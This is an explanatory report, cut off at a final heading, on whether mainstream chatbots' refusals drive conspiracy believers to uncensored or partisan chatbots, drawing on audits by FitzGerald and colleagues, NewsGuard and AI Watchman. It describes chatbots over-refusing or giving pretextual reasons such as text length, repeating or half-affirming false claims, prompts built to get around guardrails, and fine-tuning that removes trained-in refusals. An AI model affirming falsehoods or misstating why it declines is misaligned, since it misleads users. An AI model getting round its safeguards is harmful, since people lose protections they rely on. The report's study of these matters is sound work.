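# Do refusals by mainstream AI assistants send conspiracy believers to uncensored and partisan chatbots?

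## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot sometimes decline to discuss conspiracy theories. Some researchers, and some companies that sell less restricted products, think these refusals send people to other chatbots that will tell them the theories are true. Suppose a man asks one of these chatbots whether NASA faked the 1969 moon landing. It replies that it can't help with that right now and suggests he try a Google search. He takes this as a sign that somebody has something to hide, so he finds a chatbot advertised as uncensored and asks again.

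The man is hypothetical, but Google's Gemini gave this reply in November 2024 during an audit of seven chatbots, reported in *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2025). The audit's questions were about politics and elections, not the moon. The moon theory is still circulating. When astronauts flew around the moon in April 2026, social media users alleged that a film studio had staged the flight, and those posts helped spread the old Apollo theory, according to The Jakarta Post's *Artemis II lunar mission draws flood of conspiracy theories* (2026).

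In this report, the displacement claim is that refusals by mainstream assistants (general-purpose chatbots from large developers) cause users to move to systems that affirm their beliefs. No known study follows users from one chatbot to the next after a refusal, so anyone who wants to test the claim has to look for evidence on each part of it separately.

### Conspiracy theories and the people who believe them

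FitzGerald and colleagues use Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule's definition of a conspiracy theory as an explanation of an event or practice by the scheming of powerful people who try to hide their part in it. Accounts of real conspiracies, such as Watergate, also fit this definition, but they differ from claims like the faked moon landing in having authoritative evidence behind them. *Defining Conspiracy Theories in Psychology* argues that generic definitions such as this one miss some commonly accepted examples and include some claims of conspiracy that are not conspiracy theories. This problem is small for the moon landing and larger for the Kennedy assassination, where FitzGerald and colleagues concede that many questions remain open.

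In this report, a conspiracy believer is someone who thinks a particular false or unsupported conspiracy theory is definitely or probably true. Psychologists distinguish this belief from a general tendency to suspect conspiracies, which is closer to a personality trait. Someone who is curious about a theory they heard and wants to check it is not yet a believer, and may react quite differently to a refusal.

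Conspiracy believers are found on both the left and the right. In a 2021 YouGov poll, 12% of American adults thought the moon landing was definitely or probably faked, and they came from across the political spectrum. *The New GOP* (Arm and Knee, 2025) surveyed nearly 3,000 voters for the conservative Manhattan Institute and found that 36% of current Republicans thought NASA had faked Apollo 11, as quoted in NASA Watch's *Where the Moon landing hoaxers/deniers rank*. The two polls are four years apart and cover different populations, so they don't show that the theory is mainly a right-wing one. Other theories are more common on the left. In a 2026 poll described in Michigan Public's *New poll finds a majority of Americans unsure* (2026), 42% of Democrats and 7% of Republicans said the 2024 shooting at Donald Trump's rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, was staged. According to *I Did My Own Research*,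 belief in conspiracies is strongest at both political extremes. A Democrat who thinks Trump staged the shooting would presumably get little comfort from a chatbot built for conservatives, so the claim may not hold equally for all believers.

### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A chatbot consists of a language model (a program that produces text) and the software around it. Refusals can come from the model's training, its instructions, or separate filters.

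Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines fine-tuning as training on additional data after the initial training, either to fit the model to a task or to make it more useful in general. Safety fine-tuning uses data meant to make the model safer, such as risky requests paired with polite refusals. The resulting tendency to refuse is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that the model uses to turn an input into an output.

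Companies write down what they want their models to refuse. In the Model Spec, its rulebook for model behaviour, OpenAI (2025) says it wants its models to follow instructions except in specific categories that call for refusal or a "safe completion", roughly an answer without the harmful part. OpenAI intended the February 2025 revision to cover every reason its models should have for refusing, and added a commitment to "intellectual freedom", even on controversial topics.

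A system prompt is text that the company operating a chatbot places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. An instruction to avoid discussing elections can make the model refuse questions about them without retraining. An instruction to argue as a conservative or a progressive can turn the same model into a partisan chatbot, meaning one that a company markets to a political side or sets up to argue from that side's viewpoint.

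Filters are separate programs that check the user's question or the draft reply and can replace the reply with a stock message. Outsiders can't easily tell which mechanism is at work. FitzGerald and colleagues kept getting near-identical wording from Gemini and inferred that Google had deliberately made it cautious about politics, but they could not see its code, training data or instructions.

When developers publish a model's weights, anyone can download this open-weight model, run it on a private computer and alter it. The system prompt and filters belong to the hosted service, so a person who runs the model at home can write a different prompt and leave out the filters. The trained-in refusals come with the weights, but further fine-tuning can weaken or remove them. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) uses "uncensoring" only for this removal of trained-in refusals. An uncensored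 model is therefore an open-weight model that someone has altered to make it rarely refuse. An uncensored chatbot is a hosted product whose seller advertises it as free of mainstream guardrails, and it may or may not run on an uncensored model.

Removing refusals changes whether a model answers a question about the Moon landing, but it does not make the model claim the landing was faked, and the answer may still be that Apollo 11 landed.

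### Four kinds of reply

Testing the displacement claim requires distinguishing censorship from other unwelcome replies, and endorsement from a willingness to answer. People arguing about chatbots and conspiracy theories often miss these distinctions.

| Kind of reply | Example, for the question whether NASA faked the moon landing |
|---|---|
| Refusing | The chatbot can't discuss this topic; try a search engine. |
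| Correcting | No, the landing was real, and here is the evidence. |
| Presenting both sides | NASA says it landed, sceptics say it used a studio, and each has a case. |
| Affirming | Yes, NASA probably or certainly staged it. |

A correction counts as an answer, not a refusal, even if it irritates the user. For example, in *Model Specs*, the German technology site heise online looked at how ChatGPT handled lizard people and the flat earth, and ChatGPT answered that both were conspiracy narratives.

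These categories are harder to separate in practice. FitzGerald and colleagues discuss a ChatGPT reply on the Kennedy assassination that mentioned the CIA theory in its first sentence and later said that no concrete evidence supported it. They treated this as presenting both sides because the reply mentioned the CIA before Lee Harvey Oswald. Another coder might well call it a correction with a clumsy opening. Audits that define correction differently will report different correction rates, even for the same replies.

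Refusing to write something is also different from refusing to discuss it. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt of The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, reported in a 2024 essay that major chatbots refused 40% of 140 prompts on controversial subjects. One set of prompts asked for social media posts against letting transgender women compete in women's tournaments, and every chatbot refused. This is good evidence that the chatbots were reluctant to write political advocacy, but we can infer little from it about how they responded that year to someone who simply asked about the moon.

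### The claim in five steps

1. Mainstream assistants refuse questions about conspiracy theories.
2. The refusal drives users away.
3. Those users choose an uncensored or partisan chatbot, rather than a search engine, a forum or nothing.
4. The chatbot they choose affirms the belief.
5. They end up believing more strongly than they would have if the first assistant had not refused.

Two of these steps require a comparison. Some people will leave any chatbot that disagrees with them, so counting departures after refusals is not enough. The exit rate is the share of users who move to another chatbot after a given kind of response. Refusal causes displacement only to the extent that its exit rate is higher than the exit rate after, say, a correction. The step about belief also requires a comparison. If a committed believer moves to an affirming chatbot and stays exactly as convinced as before,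 that fits the claim only if an answer from the first assistant would have weakened the belief.

The rates at each step also multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 believers bring their theory to a mainstream assistant and it refuses 200 of them. If refusal makes them 10 percentage points more likely to leave than correction would, 20 leave because of it. If half of those 20 pick an uncensored or partisan chatbot, and half of the chatbots they pick affirm the theory, five of the original 1,000 reach an affirming chatbot because of a refusal. With other inputs the answer could be fifty or zero. Displacement can therefore be rare even if every step is plausible, though a small share of a very large user base can still be a lot of people. If the rate at any step is zero, displacement in this form does not happen, whatever the evidence on the other steps.

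### Who holds what

Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt wrote that refusals can push users toward echo chambers and toward chatbots that specialise in hateful content. They did not measure this effect, and their main complaint was that refusals restrict speech and access to information. Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI generated content and who or what is responsible* (2025) quotes Calvet-Bademunt making only this complaint, that heavy restriction narrows the range of perspectives a user can obtain. This narrowing would occur even if nobody switched chatbots.

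They also don't want chatbots to affirm falsehoods. In their essay, they recommend context and contrary facts instead of refusal, with exceptions for things like child sexual abuse material. In a follow-up, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) call safeguards natural and necessary, and they found that refusal rates had fallen since 2024.

FitzGerald and colleagues, at Queensland University of Technology, raise the same worry in research on conspiracy theories. They suggest that a user dissatisfied with Gemini's avoidance may move on to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. They also suggest that avoidance may work, if it discourages the user from asking further. This is the most direct rival to the displacement claim, and their audit could not show which is right because it involved no real users. Bruns (2025), a member of the team, adds in *Auditing the Responses of Generative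 AI Chatbots to Conspiracist Questioning* that avoidance leaves room for conspiratorial content to circulate unchecked. This is a weaker claim than displacement, since it can be true even if nobody changes chatbots.

The same team also wants firmer guardrails, in the form of more correction. They propose that developers identify conspiracist styles of questioning, whatever the topic, and have chatbots respond with firmly anti-conspiracist messages. They think blunt shutdowns may do nearly as much damage as endorsement. In an article for general readers, though, FitzGerald puts more weight on the danger of engaging. She objects that many chatbots won't shut down a conspiratorial conversation, and argues that allowing discussion of even a seemingly harmless theory leaves users open to more radical ones. Her case for guardrails in that article is in tension with the displacement claim, because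 a chatbot that ends the conversation does what supposedly drives people away.

Correction might drive conspiracy believers away too. FitzGerald and colleagues worry that a firm, unsympathetic rebuttal could backfire and send a curious user looking for friendlier sources. They call this backfire effect well established in one passage and disputed in another, so it offers only weak support for their worry.

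Vendors have a commercial reason to say that suppression creates their demand. In *AI Censorship Wars*, a newsletter post from April 2026, Uncensored.AI asserts that demand for its product surges whenever mainstream media and social networks engage in bias or suppression. Conservative influencers have used the product, Uncensored AI, to spread disinformation, according to research by the ratings company NewsGuard reported by Euronews (2026). The post begins with a text from ChatGPT estimating that 70–90% of users stay with moderated systems. Uncensored.AI dismisses this estimate as fabricated because it cites no study, but gives no source for its own claim that its active users rose 300% between January and April 2026. Both figures are therefore weak evidence. The vendor also counts much more than refusals as suppression, including favouring mainstream sources and calling someone a conspiracy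 theorist, so evidence about refusals alone would leave much of its claim untested.

One could also question whether displacement is a problem. FIRE, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, argues that laws should punish the use of AI for fraud or harassment but should not ban AI from discussing controversial political topics. It also objects to blocking speech before anyone has created it. Techdirt's *Creativity, Freedom Of Speech & Freedom Of Thought* goes further by raising the question of whether restrictions on chatbots affect freedom of thought as well as speech. Neither argument is about switching chatbots, but both extend easily to the view that adults may use unrestricted models and that switching is a choice, not a harm in itself. Someone who holds this view can accept the first four steps and still see nothing to fix. The remaining disagreement is over whether the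 user ends up more convinced of something false, and whether that should concern anyone else. FitzGerald and colleagues think it should, and point to research that links conspiracy beliefs with poor health choices and the rejection of science.

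## Theories of why a refused user would leave or stay

Psychologists, political scientists and economists studied how people react to unwelcome or withheld information long before chatbots existed. Several of their theories suggest why a refused user might leave, but most of these also suggest why a corrected user might leave. This is a problem for the displacement claim, which holds only if refusals drive away more people than corrections do.

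### Reactance

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people push back when they sense that they are losing a freedom. *A 50-year review of psychological reactance theory* defines reactance as the motivation to restore a threatened or lost freedom. According to *Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS?*, a study of messages meant to weaken support for the Islamic State, reactance makes people like a forbidden behavior more and makes them more likely to engage in it. It also leads them to argue against information that contradicts their views or attack its source.

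Reactance theory predicts that the refusal will make the man who asked Gemini about the moon landing want the conversation more. He may then look for a chatbot that will discuss it, but the theory does not predict where he will go. He could also regain his freedom by rewording the question or running the Google search Gemini suggested. If he never expected a chatbot to discuss the subject, the refusal has taken away very little freedom.

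Correction can cause reactance too. *When Visual Communication Backfires*, a study of messages urging Swiss residents to cut their carbon emissions, treats attempted persuasion itself as a threat to freedom. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* gives two other motives for resisting, reluctance to change and concern about deception. A refusal doesn't ask anyone to change their mind, so reluctance to change should matter only after a correction. Both refusals and corrections could raise concern about deception.

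The theory therefore doesn't settle whether a refusal or a correction loses more users, and the answer probably depends on the user. A curious user has no position to defend against a correction, but a refusal leaves their question unanswered, which may especially annoy people who dislike open questions. A committed believer has more to defend, and according to *Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS?*, people are more likely to dismiss a persuasive message when it targets an attitude they are strongly committed to.

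### Exit and complaint

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in a 1970 book that unhappy customers can either leave ("exit") or complain ("voice"). He treated leaving as generally easy unless the customer felt some loyalty, while complaining takes time and effort. By this reasoning, a refused user should leave, because opening another chatbot takes less than a minute.

In an essay reconsidering his book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1980) concluded that he had underrated voice, partly because exit can be expensive. A firm that has spent time and money training a supplier has to spend it again if it switches. Hirschman thought such costs were least evident in consumer purchases, but someone who has spent months giving a chatbot instructions and files is in a somewhat similar position to the firm.

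A refused user may also stay in order to complain, which people sometimes enjoy, or at least find worthwhile, when a public matter is at stake. In Hirschman's example, customers leave over an ugly car but protest over an unsafe one. A man who thinks Google is helping to hide a staged moon landing would surely treat Gemini's refusal like the unsafe car. He might argue with Gemini or post a screenshot of the refusal, and keep using it to collect more.

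Hirschman also described dissatisfied customers who move among equally unsatisfactory suppliers, so that each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones. A user refused by Gemini could similarly try ChatGPT and then Copilot. These moves would raise the exit rate without taking anyone to a chatbot that affirms the conspiracy theory. The companies might not notice, because their user numbers would hold steady and users who leave without complaining give no reason.

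### Agreement and distrust

Some people may leave because they want a source that agrees with them. University of Texas at Austin's *Bias in our media choices* (2012) describes communication scholar Natalie Jomini Stroud's work on partisan selective exposure, the preference for like-minded political information. A believer with this preference has a clear reason to leave a chatbot that corrects him. He has less reason to leave after a refusal, because a refusal doesn't dispute his belief.

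People can also act on this preference before any refusal. Someone who chooses a conservative chatbot for its branding may never ask a mainstream assistant the question. Finding many conspiracy believers among a partisan chatbot's users would therefore not show that refusals sent them there. Stroud's concept is also about politics, so it applies more easily to theories about the shooting at Trump's rally than to theories about the moon landing, which people across the political spectrum doubt.

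People who distrust institutions can take a refusal as evidence for the conspiracy. Barkun (2015), in *Conspiracy theories as stigmatized knowledge*, defines stigmatized knowledge as claims that universities, scientists, government agencies, major news media and similar institutions have ignored or rejected. Believers take the rejection as a sign that the claim must be true. They often see these institutions as a network whose members protect one another. If Gemini and then ChatGPT refuse to discuss the moon landing, a believer who thinks this way would count both refusals as further evidence of a hoax.

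His belief could grow stronger in this way even if he never opens another chatbot. If he does look elsewhere, he has a reason to look outside the network, and sellers of uncensored chatbots say they are outside it. Barkun's theory therefore best fits the account given by advocates of the displacement claim.

Barkun's argument also implies that correcting believers may not work, because a correction is also a rejection. He thinks that their sense of knowing what others don't partly protects them against contrary evidence. But he argues from historical cases and does not measure how many believers reason this way.

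Barkun himself argued that the boundary between the fringe and the mainstream had been weakening since the early 1990s, as the internet let conspiracy theories bypass the editors and other gatekeepers who used to keep them out. The false claim that Barack Obama was born abroad, for example, spread from one website to another, reached that of the conservative magazine National Review, and then moved to print and television. A theory that politicians repeat on television carries less stigma, so a believer has less reason to see a chatbot's refusal to discuss it as evidence of suppression. Believers who want agreement can also find it on a website or in a video, and may not need a chatbot.

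### What competing sellers would offer

Displacement also requires somebody to supply chatbots that affirm conspiracy beliefs. The best-known economic model of this kind of supply, from Mullainathan and Shleifer's *The Market for News* (2005), is about newspapers. It assumes that readers like news that fits their beliefs but dislike blatant slant. Newspapers slant by choosing which details to print. If unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%, one paper can run a headline about recession fears and another can suggest that a turnaround is near, without either printing anything false.

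If all readers share a belief, every newspaper slants towards it, and competition lowers the price without reducing the slant. The case where readers disagree is more interesting for chatbots. Suppose their beliefs are spread evenly along a line from −1 to 1. A single newspaper aims at the average, 0. If beliefs are very far apart, it still aims there but charges a price that some readers won't pay. Two competing newspapers aim at −1.5 and 1.5, beyond their most extreme readers.

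The two papers move apart so that they can charge more. Similar papers have to undercut each other, but when papers are very different, few readers will switch for a small discount. A paper loses some readers by moving away from the centre, but the higher price makes up for the loss until the two are 3 units apart. The printed news is less extreme than the papers' aims. If readers care equally about having their beliefs confirmed and about avoiding slant, each report lands halfway between the paper's aim and the facts.

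Applied to chatbots, the model predicts that partisan products will appear wherever customers disagree, whether or not mainstream assistants refuse anything. If that is right, fewer refusals would not eliminate these products. In the model, a seller can also be more extreme than any of its customers, so what people buy is a poor guide to how extreme they are.

In the model, a reader without a newspaper gets a value of zero, and a refusal is roughly the same as having no newspaper. The value of a correction is the value of its information minus the discomfort of being contradicted. A mild believer should therefore prefer a correction to a refusal, while a committed one might prefer the refusal.

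Two of the model's assumptions fit chatbots badly. Newspapers in the model move towards extremes to avoid competing on price, but free chatbots don't compete on price anyway. The newspapers also omit facts but never invent them, whereas a chatbot that agrees the moon landings were faked may well make up evidence.

The economists Gentzkow and Shapiro instead model slant as a way to earn a reputation for quality. Customers think a source is better when its reports match what they already expected, so firms slant their reports toward those expectations. In this model, competition between independent owners can reduce bias, and bias is less severe when customers get independent evidence of the truth. Customers can check a weather forecast the next day, but someone who thinks NASA faked the moon landing, and who distrusts every institution that could show otherwise, rarely gets evidence he would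 accept. So even under this more hopeful theory, a chatbot that affirms conspiracy theories could keep its reputation among believers.

### Staying, and using two chatbots

Most chatbot use has nothing to do with conspiracy theories, so someone who relies on Gemini for emails, recipes and homework may get one refusal among hundreds of useful answers. Leaving for good would mean breaking a habit, and might also mean accepting a worse product, paying for another subscription or learning to run a model at home. These are all reasons to keep the mainstream assistant, but how much they matter is unknown.

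They do much less to stop a user from opening a second chatbot for one question. The man in the example can keep Gemini for work and ask an uncensored chatbot about the moon. Google would keep him as a user, but the refusal would still have sent his question to another system. A useful exit rate has to count people like him, so a record of cancelled accounts would miss much of the movement between chatbots.

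Using two sources can even improve accuracy. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, a conscientious reader who buys two newspapers with opposite slants can recover all the facts, because each paper prints what the other leaves out. This works only if both sources report something, so a user can check an affirming chatbot against a mainstream assistant that corrects him, but not against one that refuses to answer.

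### A simple model of the harm

Some arithmetic shows how much displacement could matter next to the other cost of refusing, which is that the assistant gives up its chance to change the user's mind. Measure belief in a theory from 0 to 100, and define four quantities:

- mR is the exit rate after a refusal.
- mE is the exit rate after an engaged correction, meaning a reply that takes up the user's points and argues against them.
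- d is the average rise in belief among users who move.
- b is the average fall in belief among users who stay and are corrected.

If the assistant refuses, average belief changes by mR × d, assuming that the people who stay don't change their minds. If it engages, average belief changes by mE × d − (1 − mE) × b. Subtracting the second expression from the first gives the amount by which refusing is worse:

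(mR − mE)d + (1 − mE)b

Here (mR − mE)d is the harm from displacement and (1 − mE)b is the harm from lost correction. The table uses invented numbers, with mE fixed at 0.05 and d at 10 points.

| mR | b | Harm from displacement | Harm from lost correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| 0.40 | 10 | 3.5 | 9.5 | 13.0 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.45 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.95 | 4.45 |

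With mR at 10% and b at 10, displacement accounts for only a twentieth of the harm. It is the larger part only in the bottom row of the table, where refusals drive away 40% of users and correction barely works. With b at 1, displacement becomes the larger part once mR passes 14.5%. With b at 10, it never does, because b then equals d and mR cannot exceed 100%. Displacement can therefore be the main harm of refusing only if moving raises belief by more than correction lowers it.

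Setting d at 10 probably favors the displacement claim, because d is an average over everyone who moves, including people who end up at another mainstream assistant. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that only a quarter of movers reach a chatbot that affirms the theory. If the rest don't change their minds, that quarter would have to become 40 points more convinced on average for d to equal 10.

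The displacement term can also be negative, because committed believers may find correction more annoying than refusal and be more likely to leave after being corrected. If mR is 0.05 and mE is 0.10, refusing is still worse by 8.5 points when b is 10, but it becomes the better choice when b is below about 0.56. So if Barkun is right that believers are well protected against contrary evidence, refusing some of them could do less harm than arguing with them.

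The formula covers only one conversation. A user who switches to an affirming chatbot and talks to it every evening for a year could end up far more convinced than d indicates. The formula also assumes that d is the same whether a refusal or a correction prompted the move, although a user who leaves after a correction has at least heard the counterargument.

The assumption that refused users who stay don't change their minds is also doubtful. If they take the refusal as proof of the conspiracy and become 1 point more convinced, refusing raises average belief by another 0.9 points when mR is 0.10, which is more than the 0.5 from displacement in the top row. The formula also treats moving and staying as alternatives, so it leaves out users who hear a correction from one chatbot and an affirmation from another. Experiments have measured changes in belief like b and d, but no known study has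 measured mR or mE.

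## Audits of how mainstream assistants answer conspiracy questions

Refusals can send conspiracy believers to other chatbots only if mainstream assistants actually refuse their questions. Researchers and journalists audit this by asking several chatbots the same questions and categorizing the replies. In 2024 audits, chatbots often refused, mostly on news and politics. By the summer of 2026, they rarely refused questions with settled factual answers, though some were adjusting their answers to the user's politics.

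### How an audit works

An auditor puts the same list of questions to every chatbot and saves the replies. Some questions are neutral, such as why people think Trump staged the attempt on his life, and others are leading, such as why the CIA killed Kennedy, which assumes the theory is true. Coders then label each reply using written definitions. Usually two coders separately label some of the same replies to check how well they agree. A common measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when coders agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. In FitzGerald and colleagues' audit of seven chatbots, alpha was 0.79 for whether a reply avoided the question and 0.65 for whether it expressed disapproval, so their findings on avoidance are more trustworthy.

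Audits are good for comparing chatbots because every chatbot gets the same questions. They are worse at estimating how often real users meet a refusal, since nobody knows how closely an auditor's questions resemble what believers type. Many audits also stop after one reply, including the one by FitzGerald and colleagues, who acknowledge that a committed believer might keep asking until he gets the answer he wants.

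### Gemini's refusals in 2024

FitzGerald and colleagues collected replies in November 2024 from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4 Mini, Copilot, Perplexity, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and Grok-2 Mini in both its ordinary mode and its jokey "Fun Mode". The companies have updated these chatbots many times since, so the results describe older versions. They still bear on the displacement claim more directly than the results of most later audits, because the questions were about conspiracy theories rather than news or politics in general.

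The researchers wrote as a "casually curious" person who has heard a theory and wants to know more, not as a committed believer. Five theories were old: that officials spread harmful substances through aircraft trails ("chemtrails"), that someone other than Lee Harvey Oswald was behind Kennedy's assassination, that 9/11 was an inside job, that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, and that a global plot is replacing white populations. Four came from the news in 2024: that Democrats created Hurricane Milton, that Haitian immigrants were eating people's pets, that Trump staged the July shooting, and that Trump or his advisers rigged that year's election.

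Only Gemini avoided questions frequently, giving one of three near-identical stock replies to 36 of them. The researchers' reliability check used 63 replies, about a tenth of the total, which implies that each chatbot was asked roughly 90 questions and that Gemini refused about two in five.

These refusals mostly concerned recent politics, and FitzGerald and colleagues think a general restriction on election questions probably blocked questions about the Trump theories. When they asked about a Hurricane Milton claim, Gemini called it a conspiracy theory and said no scientific evidence supported it. The restriction apparently applied to politics rather than to all conspiracy theories, so the man asking about the moon landing might well have got an answer.

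The other chatbots usually described the theory, labelled it a conspiracy theory and countered it with facts. Across all seven, 78% of replies to leading questions, which took the theory for granted, contained a factual rebuttal, compared with 73% of replies to neutral ones. Even in 2024, conspiracy believers were much more likely to get a correction than a refusal, except when they asked Gemini about politics.

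The replies also differed by theory. Chatbots firmly rebutted the theories about 9/11, Obama's birth, chemtrails and the hurricane, and rebutted the two about Trump less often. They expressed disapproval most often when asked about Haitian immigrants or the replacement of white people. They mostly took no position on the Kennedy theories and presented them alongside the official account. FitzGerald and colleagues infer that companies build guardrails selectively, paying particular attention to anything that could make their products look racist.

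Grok's Fun Mode came closest to affirming conspiracy theories. When asked whether Trump had rigged the 2024 election, it joked that there was "evidence of smoke" and left the matter open. When asked about 9/11, it claimed to have debunked the inside-job theory, then listed websites that promote it, with a note that experts dispute them. Even Fun Mode did not present both sides when the question blamed Israel for the attacks. xAI removed the Fun Mode button in December 2024, although users could still turn the mode on by typing a request.

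### From declining to answering

The ratings company NewsGuard has audited leading chatbots since 2024. For each audit, it picks ten false claims from the news and writes three prompts about each. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* describes the prompts as a neutral one, a leading one, and a "malicious" one meant to get around the chatbot's guardrails. Many of the claims are foreign propaganda or rumours about companies, so they overlap only partly with conspiracy theories.

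The table combines results from three NewsGuard reports: *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), which covers the two Augusts; *September 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024); and *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Declined to answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
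| September 2024 | 18% | 20% | 62% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard's (2025) headline was that false answers had nearly doubled in a year. Refusals fell by 31 percentage points, while false answers rose by 17 points and debunks by 14. NewsGuard acknowledged in its press release that a broader fail rate, which counts refusals as failures, had dropped from 49% to 35%. Excluding refusals, the share of false answers still rose, from 26% to 35%, but it did not nearly double.

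The size of the increase also depends heavily on which months are compared. The share of replies containing false claims rose from 20% in July 2025 to 35% in August, but a comparison of September 2024 with July 2025 would have shown almost no change. NewsGuard uses new claims in each audit, and some are harder to debunk than others. Refusals declined much more steadily.

Each chatbot's score rests on only 30 prompts, so a single reply moves it by 3.3 percentage points. Gemini's false answers rose from 7% to 17%, which is about three more replies. Perplexity's change is too large to be explained by a few replies. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* reports that Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024 and repeated 47% of them a year later. FitzGerald and colleagues had rated it the strongest of their seven chatbots between those dates,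 so a good result in one audit may not last.

The 31% figure for August 2024 probably overstates the refusals that matter for the displacement claim. Some chatbots declined because their training data ended before the events, and a user who is told this has less reason to suspect a cover-up than one who is told the topic is off limits. Chatbots that refused malicious prompts may also have been refusing to produce propaganda, not to discuss the claim.

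NewsGuard now publishes its audits quarterly. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. NewsGuard tested the same 11 products again in May. Its public summaries of these two audits do not report how often the chatbots declined to answer. In July 2025 the monitor's subtitle still mentioned chatbots that decline to answer, but in 2026 it mentions only false claims.

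In a joint test with NPR in July 2026, reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, NewsGuard asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. Half the questions were neutral, half were leading, and none were malicious. The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. A reply counted as a debunk only if it opened with an accurate answer or a direct challenge to the premise, so refusals didn't count. Refusals therefore made up at most about a quarter of the replies, and probably far less, since the failures NPR describes are replies that repeated a falsehood or didn't challenge it.

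Gemini seems to have changed since 2024. When NewsGuard asked six chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had actually shelled, all six corrected the false premise, and Gemini attributed the claim to a Russian disinformation campaign. This is only one question, but it is politically sensitive.

### Refusals that come and go

NewsGuard changes its questions in every audit, so a change in its results could come from the chatbots or from the questions. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* by repeating identical requests. Their system, AI Watchman, asks models to repeat each of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues, such as gun policy and religion, normally every two weeks.

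In the summer of 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of these requests and its successor, GPT-5, refused 1.2%. Dai and colleagues take this as confirming OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5 would refuse less. However, about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, compared with 5% of GPT-5's. Without those, the rates would be roughly 1.2% and 1.1%, so GPT-5 may have refused sensitive subjects about as often as GPT-4.1. Dai and colleagues doubt that length was always the real reason. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, citing its length, yet it repeated longer articles more than 380 times.

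Refusal rates also changed without announcement. GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% between 18 August and 1 September 2025, while GPT-5's did not increase. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing 20% of the pages on abortion, up from none, as Texas legislators debated a bill against abortion pills. That increase came from two pages, and Dai and colleagues can only speculate about a link to the bill.

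They also found that the same request can get different results. GPT-4.1 had not previously refused a request for a page on anti-abortion movements, but it refused in 75 of 100 further runs. A user who is refused on a borderline subject can therefore sometimes get an answer by asking again, which is easier than finding another chatbot. An audit that asks each question once may also misjudge borderline subjects.

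Few conspiracy believers would ask an assistant to repeat an encyclopedia page, so the study is better evidence that refusals change over time than of how often users encounter them. When GPT-5 declined to repeat a page, it often offered a neutral summary, which someone who had asked an ordinary question might accept as an answer.

### Why refusals became rarer

Chatbots decline fewer questions partly because they can now search the web, where they once declined because their training data was out of date. NewsGuard also blames web search for many of the new false answers, because chatbots treat unreliable sites as credible.

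Developers also decided that their models should refuse less. OpenAI committed to "intellectual freedom" in February 2025, shortly after the change of US administration. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, points out that the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has sections headed "No topic is off limits" and "Don't have an agenda". But when NPR asked OpenAI about its results, the company cited an instruction to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. Under these rules, someone who asks about a faked moon landing should get a correction.

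In November 2025, Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness that also measures how often its own and competing models refuse. Meta had already advertised a lower refusal rate when it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. It said they refused debated political and social topics less than 2% of the time, down from 7% for Llama 3.3, according to Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025). Meta gave as its reason that leading models "historically have leaned left" on such topics, in an announcement quoted in 404 Media's *Facebook pushes its Llama 4 AI model to the right*. Jesse Dodge, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, told Axios that he didn't see why a company would boast about refusing less, because refusals help make a model usable for many people.

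In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which bars federal agencies from buying models that fail a test of ideological neutrality. The order can't explain most of the drop in refusals, because OpenAI and Meta had announced their changes months earlier and chatbots declined to answer only 5% of prompts in NewsGuard's audit that same month. The order also applies to government purchases and targets political slant, not refusals.

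Keeping refusals low may still help. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy under which steering a chatbot toward "undisclosed ideological objectives" could count as deceiving consumers. The New Republic, a left-leaning magazine, cites the Brennan Center's argument that companies will over-comply with a vague standard rather than risk finding out what it means. This kind of pressure could weaken corrections as well as refusals. The New Republic argues that much of what people call "woke" is a chatbot declining to confirm a conspiracy theory. If companies came to fear that declining could count as deception, the easiest response would be to present both sides.

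Assistants still show some restraint on other subjects. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found that leading models are significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression.

### Refusal rates in July 2026

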